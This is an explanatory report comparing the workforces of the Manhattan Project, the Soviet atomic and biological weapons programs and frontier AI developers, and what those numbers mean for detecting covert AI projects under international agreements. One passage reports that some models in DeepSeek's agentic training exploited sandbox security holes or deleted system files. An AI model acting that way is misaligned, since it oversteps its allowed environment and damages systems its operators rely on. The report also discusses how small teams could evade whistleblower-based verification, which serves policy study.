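# How many people it takes to build frontier AI, compared with the Manhattan Project and Soviet weapons programs, and what that means for secrecy

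## What is being compared, and why does the number of people matter?

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during World War II, had 125,310 workers at its peak in mid-1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Building a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, seems to take far fewer people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 names in the credits of OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The Manhattan Project's peak workforce was about 437 times the number of people OpenAI credited.

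The gap matters for policing an international agreement on AI. Suppose several states agree to limit AI development, and one breaks the agreement by running a covert AI project. Inspectors could look for data centers and chips, and for people willing to talk. Baker and colleagues call the search for such people personnel-based verification. They base it on the observation that large groups find it hard to collude without somebody disclosing it. Everyone who knows what the project is for is a possible source, so a smaller workforce gives inspectors fewer chances, other things being equal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists "minimizing organisation size" among the ways to evade whistleblowers.

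A company's security staff try to stop researchers from leaving with descriptions of secret training methods, whereas treaty inspectors want researchers to tell them about banned projects. The number of people involved, their loyalty and how readily they change jobs affect both kinds of disclosure, so the record of ordinary company leaks is useful, within limits, for judging treaties.

### The four programs

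The US Army took over the American work on the atomic bomb in 1942. It built factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State to make the explosive material, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico to design the weapon. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, the Army wanted to keep the project secret from Germany and Japan so that they wouldn't speed up their own work or sabotage the American plants. It also wanted the bomb's use to be as much of a surprise as possible.

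The Soviet atomic project started small during the war. Stalin made it his top priority after Hiroshima, and its scientists tested their first device on August 29, 1949. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes hundreds of research institutes, design bureaus and plants, with the most important work done in a secret city closed to outsiders. Labor camp prisoners did manual work. The CIA guessed in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were involved, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), an account of historian David Holloway's book on the project.

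The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest precedent for a covert AI project, because a treaty forbade it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of such weapons, in April 1972. At about the same time, it began a huge expansion of its own program, based on genetic engineering. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the total at nearly 50 institutes and production sites under various civilian covers, plus five military facilities. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) explains that officials classified the program above even the nuclear one, because international law allowed the nuclear weapons and was about to forbid the biological ones. A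 government can openly admit to having a legal weapon while keeping its design secret, but it must hide the very existence of an illegal weapons program.

So far, companies run most frontier AI programs. Researchers at a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind design a model, gather data and train the model by running thousands of specialized chips for months while software adjusts its internal numbers. The result is a file that someone can copy. These firms advertise their models but keep their methods secret, so their record of leaks is direct evidence of how well they protect know-how, but only indirect evidence of whether anyone could hide a whole project.

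### Who belongs to a program, and who knows about it

A program's personnel footprint is everyone whose work it needs, whether or not they know its purpose. It includes three groups. The core team is the people who design the weapon or the model and understand what they are building. The program workforce is everyone the program employs directly, including the core team. The supporting workforce is the people who work at the program's suppliers.

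| Circle | Atomic bomb program | Frontier AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | Physicists and engineers who design the bomb | Researchers and engineers who design and train the model |
| Program workforce | The core team plus plant operators, builders and clerks | The core team plus the developer's other staff, such as product teams |
| Supporting workforce | Miners and equipment makers | Chip makers, data center builders, cloud staff and data labelers |

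*Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) credits General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, with understanding that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical components. Wellerstein's monthly figures support this view. Construction and plant operation account for nearly all the employment, while Los Alamos and its associated sites employed a couple of thousand people at most. Comparing only those sites with OpenAI's 287 people lowers the ratio from 437 to about seven.

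Even the figure of seven is uncertain. Many Los Alamos employees did no design work. OpenAI marked only 85 of its contributors as core, whereas the credits for Google DeepMind's Gemini list 1,254 names. Baker and colleagues add that such lists probably omit data center staff, supplier staff and the developer's own product staff. In its paper, OpenAI thanks Microsoft Azure, the cloud service that supported GPT-4's training, but apparently does not list Azure's employees as contributors.

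Some of the difference in headcount comes from who is counted. The Army had to build its own factories, so the Manhattan Project's total includes the workers who built Hanford. An AI company can buy chips and rent data centers, so the people who make them work for other companies and aren't included in its total.

Secrecy depends less on how many people a program employs than on how many know enough to reveal what it is for. This informed group includes people from all three circles. Everyone on the core team belongs to it by definition. Most builders at Oak Ridge did not. Wellerstein mentions workers who died in accidents there without knowing that they were part of an atomic project. At a supplier, a sales manager who handles a strange order might belong to the group, while the people who fill the order do not.

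Program managers try to limit how many people know the secret through compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information their task requires, but this works imperfectly. Biopreparat employees, even managers, were not cleared to know about high-level decisions on biological weapons. Zilinskas found that they still learned some of this from military scientists, who let it slip while working alongside them or in relaxed moments. People outside the program can also learn about it. Wasil and colleagues count local residents among the potential whistleblowers, and no employer has vetted them or can discipline them.

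An inspector would therefore most like to know the size of the informed group. Nobody publishes that number. Headcounts of the core team and the program workforce are proxies for it, and their quality varies a good deal between programs.

### How a secret gets out, and who hears it

A leak is any release of protected information, deliberate or accidental, to someone not entitled to it. Accidental leaks are more common. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that Manhattan Project investigators looked into many unauthorized disclosures and found that most came from carelessness or ignorance. They still treated every case seriously because a careless remark might have been a sign of espionage.

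Whistleblowing is the deliberate disclosure of suspected wrongdoing to an authority, an inspector or the public. In an example from Wasil and colleagues, three insiders revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement. Espionage means secretly passing information to a foreign state while remaining in one's position. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British bomb team who joined Los Alamos in 1944, did this for the Soviet Union. Defection means leaving a program or country and taking its knowledge to a rival. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and his account led American and British leaders to confront Mikhail Gorbachev, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). An AI researcher who moves to another company also takes knowledge along, but this is a job change and usually legal.

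Different kinds of information leak through these routes. A careless remark may reveal little more than that a project exists. A spy who keeps his post can pass on drawings and measurements for years. A defector brings tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents do not fully record, but loses access to anything new. A rival trying to catch up most wants drawings and know-how. An inspector needs much less, since one credible report that a banned project exists may be enough to justify a closer look.

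It also matters who receives the information. The public, a rival state and an inspectorate are separate audiences, and a program can be secret from one but known to another. Most Americans first heard of the atomic bomb in August 1945, when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima, but Soviet intelligence had known since September 1941 that Britain had decided to build one. Fuchs later supplied key information on implosion, the technique of squeezing nuclear material with conventional explosives until it detonates, along with a sketch of the American bomb and its important dimensions. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin and his closest colleagues were well informed about the Manhattan Project by the eve of the first test.

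Soviet leaders made surprisingly little of the intelligence they received. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on futile work. So even a well-placed source helps only if somebody believes the source. An inspectorate acting on one informant's word would face the same doubt.

### Fewer sources, or more talkative ones?

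People tend to draw one of two opposed conclusions from a small AI workforce. One is that fewer people means fewer leaks. The National Counterintelligence Center's account of the Manhattan Project supports this. The project recruited thousands of people from all parts of the country and almost every conceivable background, so some potential spies were likely to get in, however efficient the vetting. Project leaders felt forced to assume that Germany, Japan and even the Soviet Union would learn of the work sooner or later. A core AI team of a few hundred gives a foreign intelligence service far fewer people to approach, and security staff can watch each of them more closely.

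The rival hypothesis is that a few independent, mobile experts are each far more likely to talk than a plant worker was. They understand what they are building, they have friends at competing firms and offers from abroad, and their employers cannot easily replace them. There is some support for this view in the history of the Manhattan Project, which Wellerstein notes rejected a huge number of applicants for jobs at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Counterintelligence officers also distrusted J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist Groves had chosen to direct Los Alamos, because of his past Communist associations. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Although this doesn't show that Oppenheimer leaked anything, it is evidence that officials relax vetting when talent is scarce, and the core team of a frontier AI program consists largely of scarce talent.

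Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Call the chance that one informed person exposes the secret in a given year the per-person leak rate. If 10,000 people know the secret and the rate is 1 in 100,000, the program can expect 0.1 exposures a year. If only 200 people know it but the rate is 1 in 2,000, the expected number is the same, because the group is fifty times smaller but each member is fifty times likelier to talk. Baker and colleagues include both factors when they write that the effectiveness of whistleblower programs depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices".

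Headcount alone looks like a poor guide to whether a project can stay secret. The Soviet atomic project may have employed 460,000 people, but American intelligence badly misjudged its progress. According to the National Security Archive, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test in September 1949, CIA analysts were still repeating an estimate that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The United States discovered the error from fallout that its monitors had picked up in the atmosphere, not from an informant.

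People in the Soviet biological weapons program differed greatly in their willingness to talk about it. Several scientists from its civilian side defected, and others published memoirs or gave interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed. Zilinskas writes that none of the military officers and officials who operated the program has spoken or written about it except to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. The number of people on each side probably doesn't explain a difference this large. Military discipline and the fear of punishment are more likely explanations, and a private AI company can impose only mild versions of either.

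## How many people worked on the American and Soviet weapons programs?

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but far more people worked on the project at some point. The Manhattan District, the Army organization in charge, compiled a secret personnel history after the war. Wellerstein reads one of its charts as showing about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. For the period up to August 1945, when the United States dropped the bombs on Japan, Wellerstein estimates about 485,000 hires, nearly four times the peak workforce.

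### Peak and cumulative counts

The gap comes from turnover. A site that needs 1,000 builders and loses 20% of them every month must hire 200 replacements a month, so 3,400 people will have worked there by the end of the year, though never more than 1,000 at once. Hanford lost an average of 20% of its construction workers a month. Oak Ridge lost 17% of its construction workers a month, but only 6.6% of the people who ran its plants. At 6.6%, filling 1,000 jobs for a year would take about 1,800 people.

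Among Hanford's construction workers, resignations outnumbered dismissals three to one. Illness was the most common reason for resigning (26%), followed by a move elsewhere (19%) and another job (14%). Only 2% complained about wages. The Manhattan District history also cites the isolation of the sites, the shortage of housing and the security rules. Workers who quit while their employer still needed them did not get a certificate of availability, and without one they were in theory barred from other jobs for sixty days. The penalty was mild, and hundreds of thousands of people left with whatever knowledge of the project they had picked up.

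People who have quit can still talk, so the total number of people who ever worked on a program matters more for secrecy than the most who worked on it at once. But turnover was fastest among construction workers, who generally knew least, so the figure of 485,000 greatly overstates how many people knew anything worth revealing.

The total is also less certain than the peak, because Wellerstein assumed that contractors replaced about 17% of their workers every month throughout the project. Real turnover varied widely, reaching about 42% in Oak Ridge construction in November 1945. The total also probably counts some people more than once. The District's exit interviewers tried to persuade departing workers to return and steered surplus workers from one contractor or site to another, so one person could account for several hires. The National Park Service credits over 500,000 people with contributing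 to the project, but its figure includes political leaders.

In late 1942 the Manhattan Project was still mostly plans. Construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about a year to reach full strength and peaked in early 1944. Running the plants then became the main job, and Oak Ridge needed far more operators than Hanford. The couple of thousand people at Los Alamos and its associated sites barely show up on Wellerstein's employment chart. The chart covers contractors' employees, so it probably leaves out many of the soldiers who worked at the laboratory. PBS puts the population of Los Alamos, including families, at over 6,000 by the end of the war.

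A workforce of this size made even ordinary labor relations a security problem. Union disputes normally led to public hearings, which could have revealed classified information. According to the Manhattan District history, the national labor board agreed to suspend action on union petitions, and District officials sat in on union meetings at Oak Ridge.

### Why the bomb needed so many workers

Making the explosive material for the bomb required an industry, much larger than the laboratory needed to design it. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ slightly in weight. Only uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of the metal, was suitable for a uranium bomb. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, early calculations suggested that an explosion would need roughly 25 to 40 kilograms of it. Even with perfect extraction, that amount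 would require about four to six tonnes of natural uranium.

Uranium's isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate them by their small difference in weight. In one method, gaseous diffusion, they turned uranium into a gas and pumped it through porous barriers. The lighter atoms get through slightly faster, so each barrier enriches the gas only a little, and a plant needs a very long series of them. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* describes the American approach as brute force.

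Making plutonium didn't require isotope separation, but it did require its own plants. Inside a reactor, splitting uranium-235 atoms release neutrons, and some of these convert the common isotope, uranium-238, into plutonium. Medvedev writes that an industrial reactor of the Soviet type needed at least 150 tonnes of natural uranium. After months of operation, workers had to remove the intensely radioactive uranium, dissolve it in acid and separate out the plutonium. Both countries pursued uranium-235 and plutonium at the same time because neither wanted to rely on a single method.

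The Soviet Union also had to find uranium. The Americans could use ore from the Belgian Congo, but in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where most of their ore would come from. Even rich Soviet ore contained only about 0.1 percent uranium. Soviet plants needed about 2,000 tonnes of ore to produce one tonne of concentrate, and in the first years donkeys and camels carried the ore along mountain paths.

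### From about a thousand people to 600,000

The Soviet project was small until the end of the war. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian estimates that it had about a thousand people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. That May, its leaders asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory, including support staff. Shamberg gives a total of only 565 workers at the uranium mines in April 1945, including construction workers.

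The Soviet program expanded after Hiroshima. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 that show over 600,000 people involved in one way or another. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected and mined inside the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction. About 100,000 worked at the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium center and similar sites.

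Wellerstein compares an estimate of 600,000 people for the Soviet project with the American cumulative total and finds them similar. However, Holloway's figures look like a snapshot of one year, so they should be compared with the American peak of 125,310. On that basis, the Soviet project was almost five times as large. But the American count apparently excludes the miners in the Congo, so a closer comparison would leave out the Soviet project's roughly 300,000 people in mining and prospecting. The remaining Soviet workforce was about 2.4 times the American peak.

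Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because by 1951 the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb, was building a second set of plants and was working on a hydrogen bomb. For the years before the first test, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004), a review of a book by the nuclear industry veteran Arkadii Kruglov, gives only a rough figure of hundreds of thousands of workers in the late 1940s, including builders.

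In 1950 the CIA guessed that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb project, which now looks reasonable given how fast the project was growing. That guess was better than the agency's forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb. The analysts who made those forecasts had warned that any ten-year estimate of Soviet production capacity was "at best educated guesswork".

### Prisoners, soldiers and closed cities

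Many of the Soviet workers were forced laborers. Combine No. 6, the enterprise that mined and processed uranium across Soviet Central Asia, had 18,000 workers in 1950, of whom 7,210 (40%) were prisoners. The secret police had taken over uranium mining in December 1944, after the previous managers failed to find volunteers, and picked prisoners with experience in mining, chemistry or engineering from other camps.

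The prisoner count understates forced labor at the combine because it leaves out several thousand deportees, including Crimean Tatars and Moldavians. From 1948 the Moldavians had a legal right to go home, but Medvedev writes that the authorities kept them there for fear that they would reveal the uranium mining.

Prisoners also built the closed cities, secret towns that housed the plants and laboratories. Their code names consisted of a real place name and a number. Arzamas-16, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, lay 75 kilometers from the real Arzamas. Medvedev gives these figures for four of the camps:

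| Closed city | Main work | Prisoners in the camp |
|---|---|---|
| Arzamas-16 | Designing and assembling bombs | More than 10,000 at the end of 1947 |
| Chelyabinsk-40 | Making plutonium | 20,376 at the end of 1947 |
| Sverdlovsk-44 | Separating uranium isotopes | More than 18,000 in 1950–51 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Making plutonium underground | 27,314 in January 1953 |

Soldiers worked alongside the prisoners. At Chelyabinsk-40, builders, prisoners and military construction troops together numbered 45,000 in 1948. Many of the soldiers had survived German captivity or lived under German occupation, so the Soviet authorities distrusted them. One soldier recalled that their conditions were much like those in the labor camps.

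The prisoner counts for the four camps and Combine No. 6 add up to about 83,000, or 14% of the official total for 1951. This is only a rough guide, because the dates differ and the sum leaves out other camps, the deportees, the soldiers, and the German prisoners of war in the East European mines, who numbered nearly 50,000 in 1948. The true share of forced labor was probably well above 14%.

*The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, an earlier article by Medvedev in The Moscow Times, makes a much higher claim of "millions of prisoners". Medvedev inferred this from the size of the construction task and the number of people who returned from German captivity, and it does not fit an official total of about 600,000 unless turnover was enormous. The article also quotes CIA documents that put about 25,000 captive soldiers and 60,000 convicts at Chelyabinsk-40 in 1956. The CIA figures are far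 higher than those Medvedev later took from Soviet archives, though they are for a later date. The archival counts are safer to use.

Soviet officials handled turnover very differently from American officials. Prisoners who had finished their sentences at Arzamas-16 knew where the laboratory was, so releasing them was a security risk. In December 1948 an order sent 2,000 former prisoners from the city to a camp in the Magadan region, in the far northeast. Freed prisoners and discharged soldiers from other atomic sites followed. By January 1952 the region held 10,348 such people, under guard and on compulsory three-year contracts. Officials sent them to remote mines and kept people from different sites apart, so that they couldn't piece the program together.

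Free employees faced restrictions as well. At the most secret sites they could not resign, and the authorities forbade transfers between sites. The exiles began to leave in 1954–55, after Stalin's death, but they had to sign a permanent promise of silence and could live only in certain regions. The Soviet project could therefore employ several times as many people as the American one without releasing a comparable number of people who knew about the work.

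### The biological weapons program

The numbers for the Soviet biological program are much less reliable. Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1974, had an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 staff. Estimates for the whole program, including the military institutes and a branch that developed diseases of crops and livestock, are as high as 65,000.

The sources for both figures are weaker than the Manhattan District's monthly records. Much of what outsiders know about Biopreparat's structure comes from former insiders, above all Ken Alibek, its first deputy director from 1988 to 1992. Historians have had to rely on such accounts and scattered documents. Someone in Alibek's position would know the organization well but might not have seen a full count of the people on the military side.

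It is also unclear how many of these people worked on weapons. By 1988 Biopreparat had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's vaccine production. Some of its factories made civilian products and would have switched to weapons only in a war. These factories were essential to the program's plans, and their staff officially belonged to it, but a production worker there might have spent a whole career making medicines.

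The Soviet biological weapons program had a modest workforce compared with the atomic project, and it was spread over many sites. Biopreparat facilities averaged 750 to 1,000 people each. Because microbes multiply by themselves, the program didn't need an enrichment industry or hundreds of thousands of miners. Such a program needs only laboratories, fermentation plants and test sites, most of which look like those of a normal pharmaceutical industry.

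### How many people knew the purpose?

No program left a reliable count of its informed group. The ranges below are inferences from clearances, job types and a few contemporary remarks.

| Program | Workforce | Possible informed group |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at the peak | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Soviet atomic project | Over 600,000 in 1951 | 5,000 to 100,000 |
| Soviet biological program | 30,000 to 65,000 | 6,500 to 32,500 |

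The lower figure for the Manhattan Project comes from Life magazine, as quoted by PBS. Life wrote in 1945 that perhaps a thousand people knew the work involved atoms, and that no more than a few dozen knew its "full meaning". A few dozen is hard to believe if "full meaning" just means that the goal was a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, senior scientists and engineers at Los Alamos wore white badges, generally knew the goal and could attend Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress. Workers with lower clearance wore red or blue badges. Guards wore yellow badges, which let them into secure areas but gave them no access to classified information, according to the museum's *The Faces of Project Y*.

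A count of white badges, if one exists, would be a good proxy for the number of informed people at Los Alamos. The upper figure of 4,000 assumes that all of the couple of thousand staff there knew, along with about as many scientists, managers and officers elsewhere. That is probably too high, but it is still only about 3% of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, and much closer to the size of a modern AI company than the project's full payroll is.

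Better records may never turn up. Truslow (1973) writes in *Manhattan District History* that staff at Los Alamos conducted much of their business orally to keep it secret and destroyed some of the data. Even the name "Los Alamos" was classified. Army engineers who surveyed another possible site for the laboratory made no recommendation because they didn't know what the site was for.

The Soviet atomic project's purpose was harder to hide from its own workers than the Manhattan Project's. After August 1945, anyone who followed the news knew that uranium could make a bomb, so a worker in a secret uranium plant could guess what the plant was for. If the informed share was the same as in the Manhattan Project, between about 1% and 3%, some 5,000 to 19,000 people knew. If everyone in the laboratories and the enrichment and plutonium plants had worked it out, the number was closer to 100,000. The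 range is wide mainly because there is little evidence of what workers knew.

Some people knew the purpose of their own site, but only senior scientists and administrators knew that the other atomic sites existed. A soldier who helped dig the foundations at Chelyabinsk-40 recalled not knowing what the building was for. By the end of 1948, the Soviet Union employed roughly 300 German specialists and skilled workers, who went home in 1953. They knew a good deal about the uranium research, but Shamberg notes that Soviet officials kept them away from weapon design.

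For the biological program, the range is a guess that assumes between a tenth and a half of 65,000 people knew its purpose. A scientist making plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics would almost certainly have known, but a packer in a vaccine factory might well not have. The proportion who knew was probably higher than in the atomic projects, because the program had more researchers and fewer builders and miners relative to its size. But an employee could know that an institute grew dangerous microbes and still believe the work was for defense, which the treaty allowed. That employee could lead an inspector to the right building without being able to tell the inspector that anything illegal happened there.

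## How many people does it take to build a frontier AI model?

Published credits suggest that between a few hundred and a little over a thousand people built each of the leading models of 2023 and 2024. Baker and colleagues counted the distinct names in three companies' papers, leaving out external collaborators.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Core share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 30% |
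| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 42% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | 57% |

These models are old, and each company decided for itself who counted as a contributor and who counted as core. Google DeepMind listed more than eight times as many core contributors as OpenAI did. Much of that gap probably comes from how the companies defined "core," since Google is unlikely to have needed eight times as many essential people to build a comparable product.

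### What a contributor list measures

Someone on such a list may have worked on the model for three years or three weeks. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) credits Google's co-founder Sergey Brin in the same long list as everyone else. The order of the names doesn't show who contributed most either, because the initials of the first few dozen first names spell out "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash".

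Contributor lists also include people who have left. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes a full list with its models and marks anyone who has left with an asterisk. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) marks 10 of its 270 researchers and engineers this way. A contributor list is therefore closer to a count of everyone who ever worked on the project than to a headcount on a given day. The difference is about 4% for DeepSeek, whereas the Manhattan Project hired nearly four times as many people as it employed at its peak.

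Adding up team sizes counts some people more than once. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists 11 people who worked on data for the first stage of training, 17 for the middle stage and 30 for the last. Those 58 entries cover only 35 people, because many worked on more than one stage. Seven worked on all three, and they matter more for secrecy than their number suggests because each could describe the whole sequence.

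More people are omitted than counted twice. Besides the data center, supplier and product staff mentioned earlier, outside testers can go uncounted. DeepSeek thanks its testers in an acknowledgment but does not list them as authors. Data annotators, who write or grade the examples that a model learns from, appear in some lists but not others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists them as a separate group of at least 18 people. The next list, for DeepSeek-V4, has no such group. At least two of the annotators' names then reappear under "business and compliance" in the list for a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

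Six other names moved from "research and engineering" to "business and compliance" between the lists for DeepSeek-V4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which came out about five months apart. Those people may have changed jobs, or someone may have tidied up the list. Either way, an outsider who used the headings to work out who understood the model would get some people wrong.

### Have the teams grown?

They have, at least at the Chinese companies that publish comparable lists. DeepSeek is the easiest to follow because it has used much the same format for several models.

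| DeepSeek model | Date | Research and engineering | Business and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | December 2025 | about 210 | – |
| V4 | April 2026 | 270 | 48 |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | about 465 | about 125 |

The figure for V3.2 is an estimate based on names that come before S in the alphabet, among which V3.2 lists 94 researchers and engineers and V4 lists 119. DeepSeek credited 72% more researchers and engineers on V4.1-Flash than it had five months earlier, even though developers usually give the "Flash" label to their smaller and cheaper models.

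Most of this growth looks real. Hale reported in June that DeepSeek wanted to at least double the size of every department (*'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*, 2026). In September, DeepSeek advertised about 150 more posts, all for engineers rather than researchers (Tao, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, 2026).

Developers need many engineers because they now train models to act as agents, which use software tools over many steps. Each practice attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model can run commands without damaging anything else. DeepSeek's engineers report that V4.1 needed millions of sandboxes running at once, and that some of the models being trained exploited security holes or deleted system files. Engineers have to build these systems and repair them. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) reported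 in *DeepSeek发新论文，作者超百人* (2026) that the company's paper on its sandbox platform alone had more than 100 authors, which is more people than OpenAI named as core contributors to the whole of GPT-4.

Author lists have also grown for Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) reproduces the list for Kimi K2, from 2025, in its references, and *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) does the same for Kimi K3, from July 2026. Between the surnames Jiang and Lin, the number of authors rose from 17 to 37. This is a small sample, but a doubling in about a year fits the growth at DeepSeek.

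*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 core contributors and more than 60 others for one model in Alibaba's Qwen family. This was a specialized model rather than Qwen's main text model, so its team would have relied on work by colleagues whom the report does not credit.

None of these counts is the minimum needed to build a frontier model. Companies hire to move fast, serve customers and try several ideas at once, and a covert project could do without some of that. A much smaller team can produce a large language model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 people for a government-supported South Korean model: 18 who worked on the model, 20 on data, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance. But A.X K2 is not a frontier model, and its builders could learn from techniques others had already published.

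DeepSeek-V4 is a better guide to what a few hundred people can do. In DeepSeek's own tests of practical Chinese writing, evaluators preferred it to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 63% of comparisons. On harder instructions and longer exchanges, it lost narrowly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, by 46% to 52%. DeepSeek chose which of its tests to publish, and these cover only writing. Still, 270 researchers and engineers evidently got close to the frontier, so a covert project that accepted being some months behind could probably manage with a core team in the low hundreds. A project that aimed to lead the field would probably need more people.

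### From credits to payrolls

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people. Many of them sell the models, build apps around them, handle legal work or answer customers, and have little to do with training. Total headcount therefore overstates the size of the core team, just as the Manhattan Project's payroll does.

DeepSeek is much smaller. 冯 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek无人创业* that it had only a few hundred employees in November 2026, when investors valued it at more than 500 billion yuan. V4.1-Flash credits roughly 590 people, a similar number, which suggests that the list covers nearly the whole company. DeepSeek's entire staff may therefore be smaller than the group of core contributors Google DeepMind named for Gemini.

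At a company this small, almost everyone who works on the program is also in the informed group. 冯 describes a research organization with roughly two levels, the founder Liang Wenfeng and everyone else, where information moves quickly. This helps research but makes compartmentalization harder. General Groves could keep a Hanford electrician ignorant because the job required no physics, whereas an engineer investigating a failed training run needs to know what the run was supposed to do.

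An engineer working on a large training run might not know whether it is legal. If an agreement required companies to declare such runs, the engineer might never see the declaration, and only managers, lawyers and a few others might know that the company had hidden the run. Most of the technical staff know an ordinary trade secret, but far fewer people might know about a treaty violation, unless the treaty banned the project itself.

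### The people outside the company

AI developers have so few employees partly because they spend their money on machines. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) describes a national AI program that takes the same share of the American economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, which was 0.4%, or about $122 billion a year today. That is a little under $1 million a year for each of 125,310 workers, or about $97 million a year for each of the 1,254 people credited on Gemini.

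Most of that money would go to computing rather than salaries, and Berg and Ho expect hardware to account for about 80% of the computing cost. They estimate that a larger budget, modeled on the Apollo moon program, could buy the United States computing power equal to 27 million H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The 27 million figure is 13 to 18 times that, although the program would need fewer physical chips because newer ones are more powerful.

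Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, each employ tens of thousands of people, and other firms supply the memory and the production machines. But it would be wrong to count all these employees toward one AI model, because a chip factory serves hundreds of customers, whereas the operators at Oak Ridge worked only for the Manhattan Project.

A fairer method is to count only each project's share of the work. A developer that bought 100,000 H100s in 2024 took 5% to 7% of that year's shipments, so its headcount should include 500 to 700 for every 10,000 people who spent the year making H100s. This is a sensible way to measure labor, but it doesn't work well for secrecy because the developer's share of the work was spread across all 10,000 people, hardly any of whom knew where the chips were going.

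Data center builders are easier to count toward a particular project because they work at one site. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, built its Colossus data center in just over four months. Berg and Ho note that 16 months would normally be very impressive for such a project. Building faster requires a larger crew, which could make secrecy harder even though the site is under construction for less time.

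Suppose that a data center of this size takes 32,000 worker-months to build and 200 people to run. Both figures are invented. The assumed turnover rate is 17% a month, the same as among construction workers at Oak Ridge.

| Construction time | Average crew | People who ever worked there | Permanent staff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 2,000 | about 7,400 | 200 |
| 4 months | 8,000 | about 13,400 | 200 |

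Turnover on a modern site is probably lower. With no turnover, 2,000 people would have seen the slower site and 8,000 the faster one, so building faster still creates more witnesses. In either case, the builders far outnumber the people who stay. Unlike Oak Ridge in the 1940s, where a large workforce of plant operators took over from the builders, a finished data center needs only a relatively small staff of technicians, guards and electricians.

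The remaining staff may or may not be on the developer's payroll. In April 2026, DeepSeek advertised for data center staff for the first time, to work at its own site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to DoNews' *DeepSeekV4*. A technician in that job belongs to the program workforce if employed by DeepSeek and to the supporting workforce if employed by a cloud company, but would know just as much either way. Part of DeepSeek's growth in 2026 may therefore come from taking over work that other companies' employees used to do.

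Data labelers are the hardest part of the supporting workforce to count. Developers have long paid contractors to write and grade examples, and a contractor's worker may never learn which model the examples are for. DeepSeek now has AI agents build many of its practice tasks, which the company says used to take substantial manual effort. But it also asks employees and "external partners" to use its latest model in their daily work and, if they are willing, to send back records of that use. A partner who uses the model all day learns far more about it than a labeler who grades isolated answers, including roughly how capable it is, which could be exactly what an inspector wants to know.

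### Comparing like with like

People often compare everyone who worked on the bomb with the people who designed the AI model. The first row of this table shows that comparison, and the other rows compare groups whose work or knowledge was more similar.

| What is compared | Weapons program | AI | How many times larger the weapons figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole workforce against model team | 125,310 at the Manhattan Project's peak | 287 (GPT-4) to 1,254 (Gemini) | 100 to 437 |
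| Design site against model team | About 2,000 at Los Alamos and associated sites | 287 to 1,254 | 1.6 to 7 |
| People who knew the purpose against model team | 1,000 to 4,000 in the Manhattan Project | 287 to 1,254 | 0.8 to 14 |
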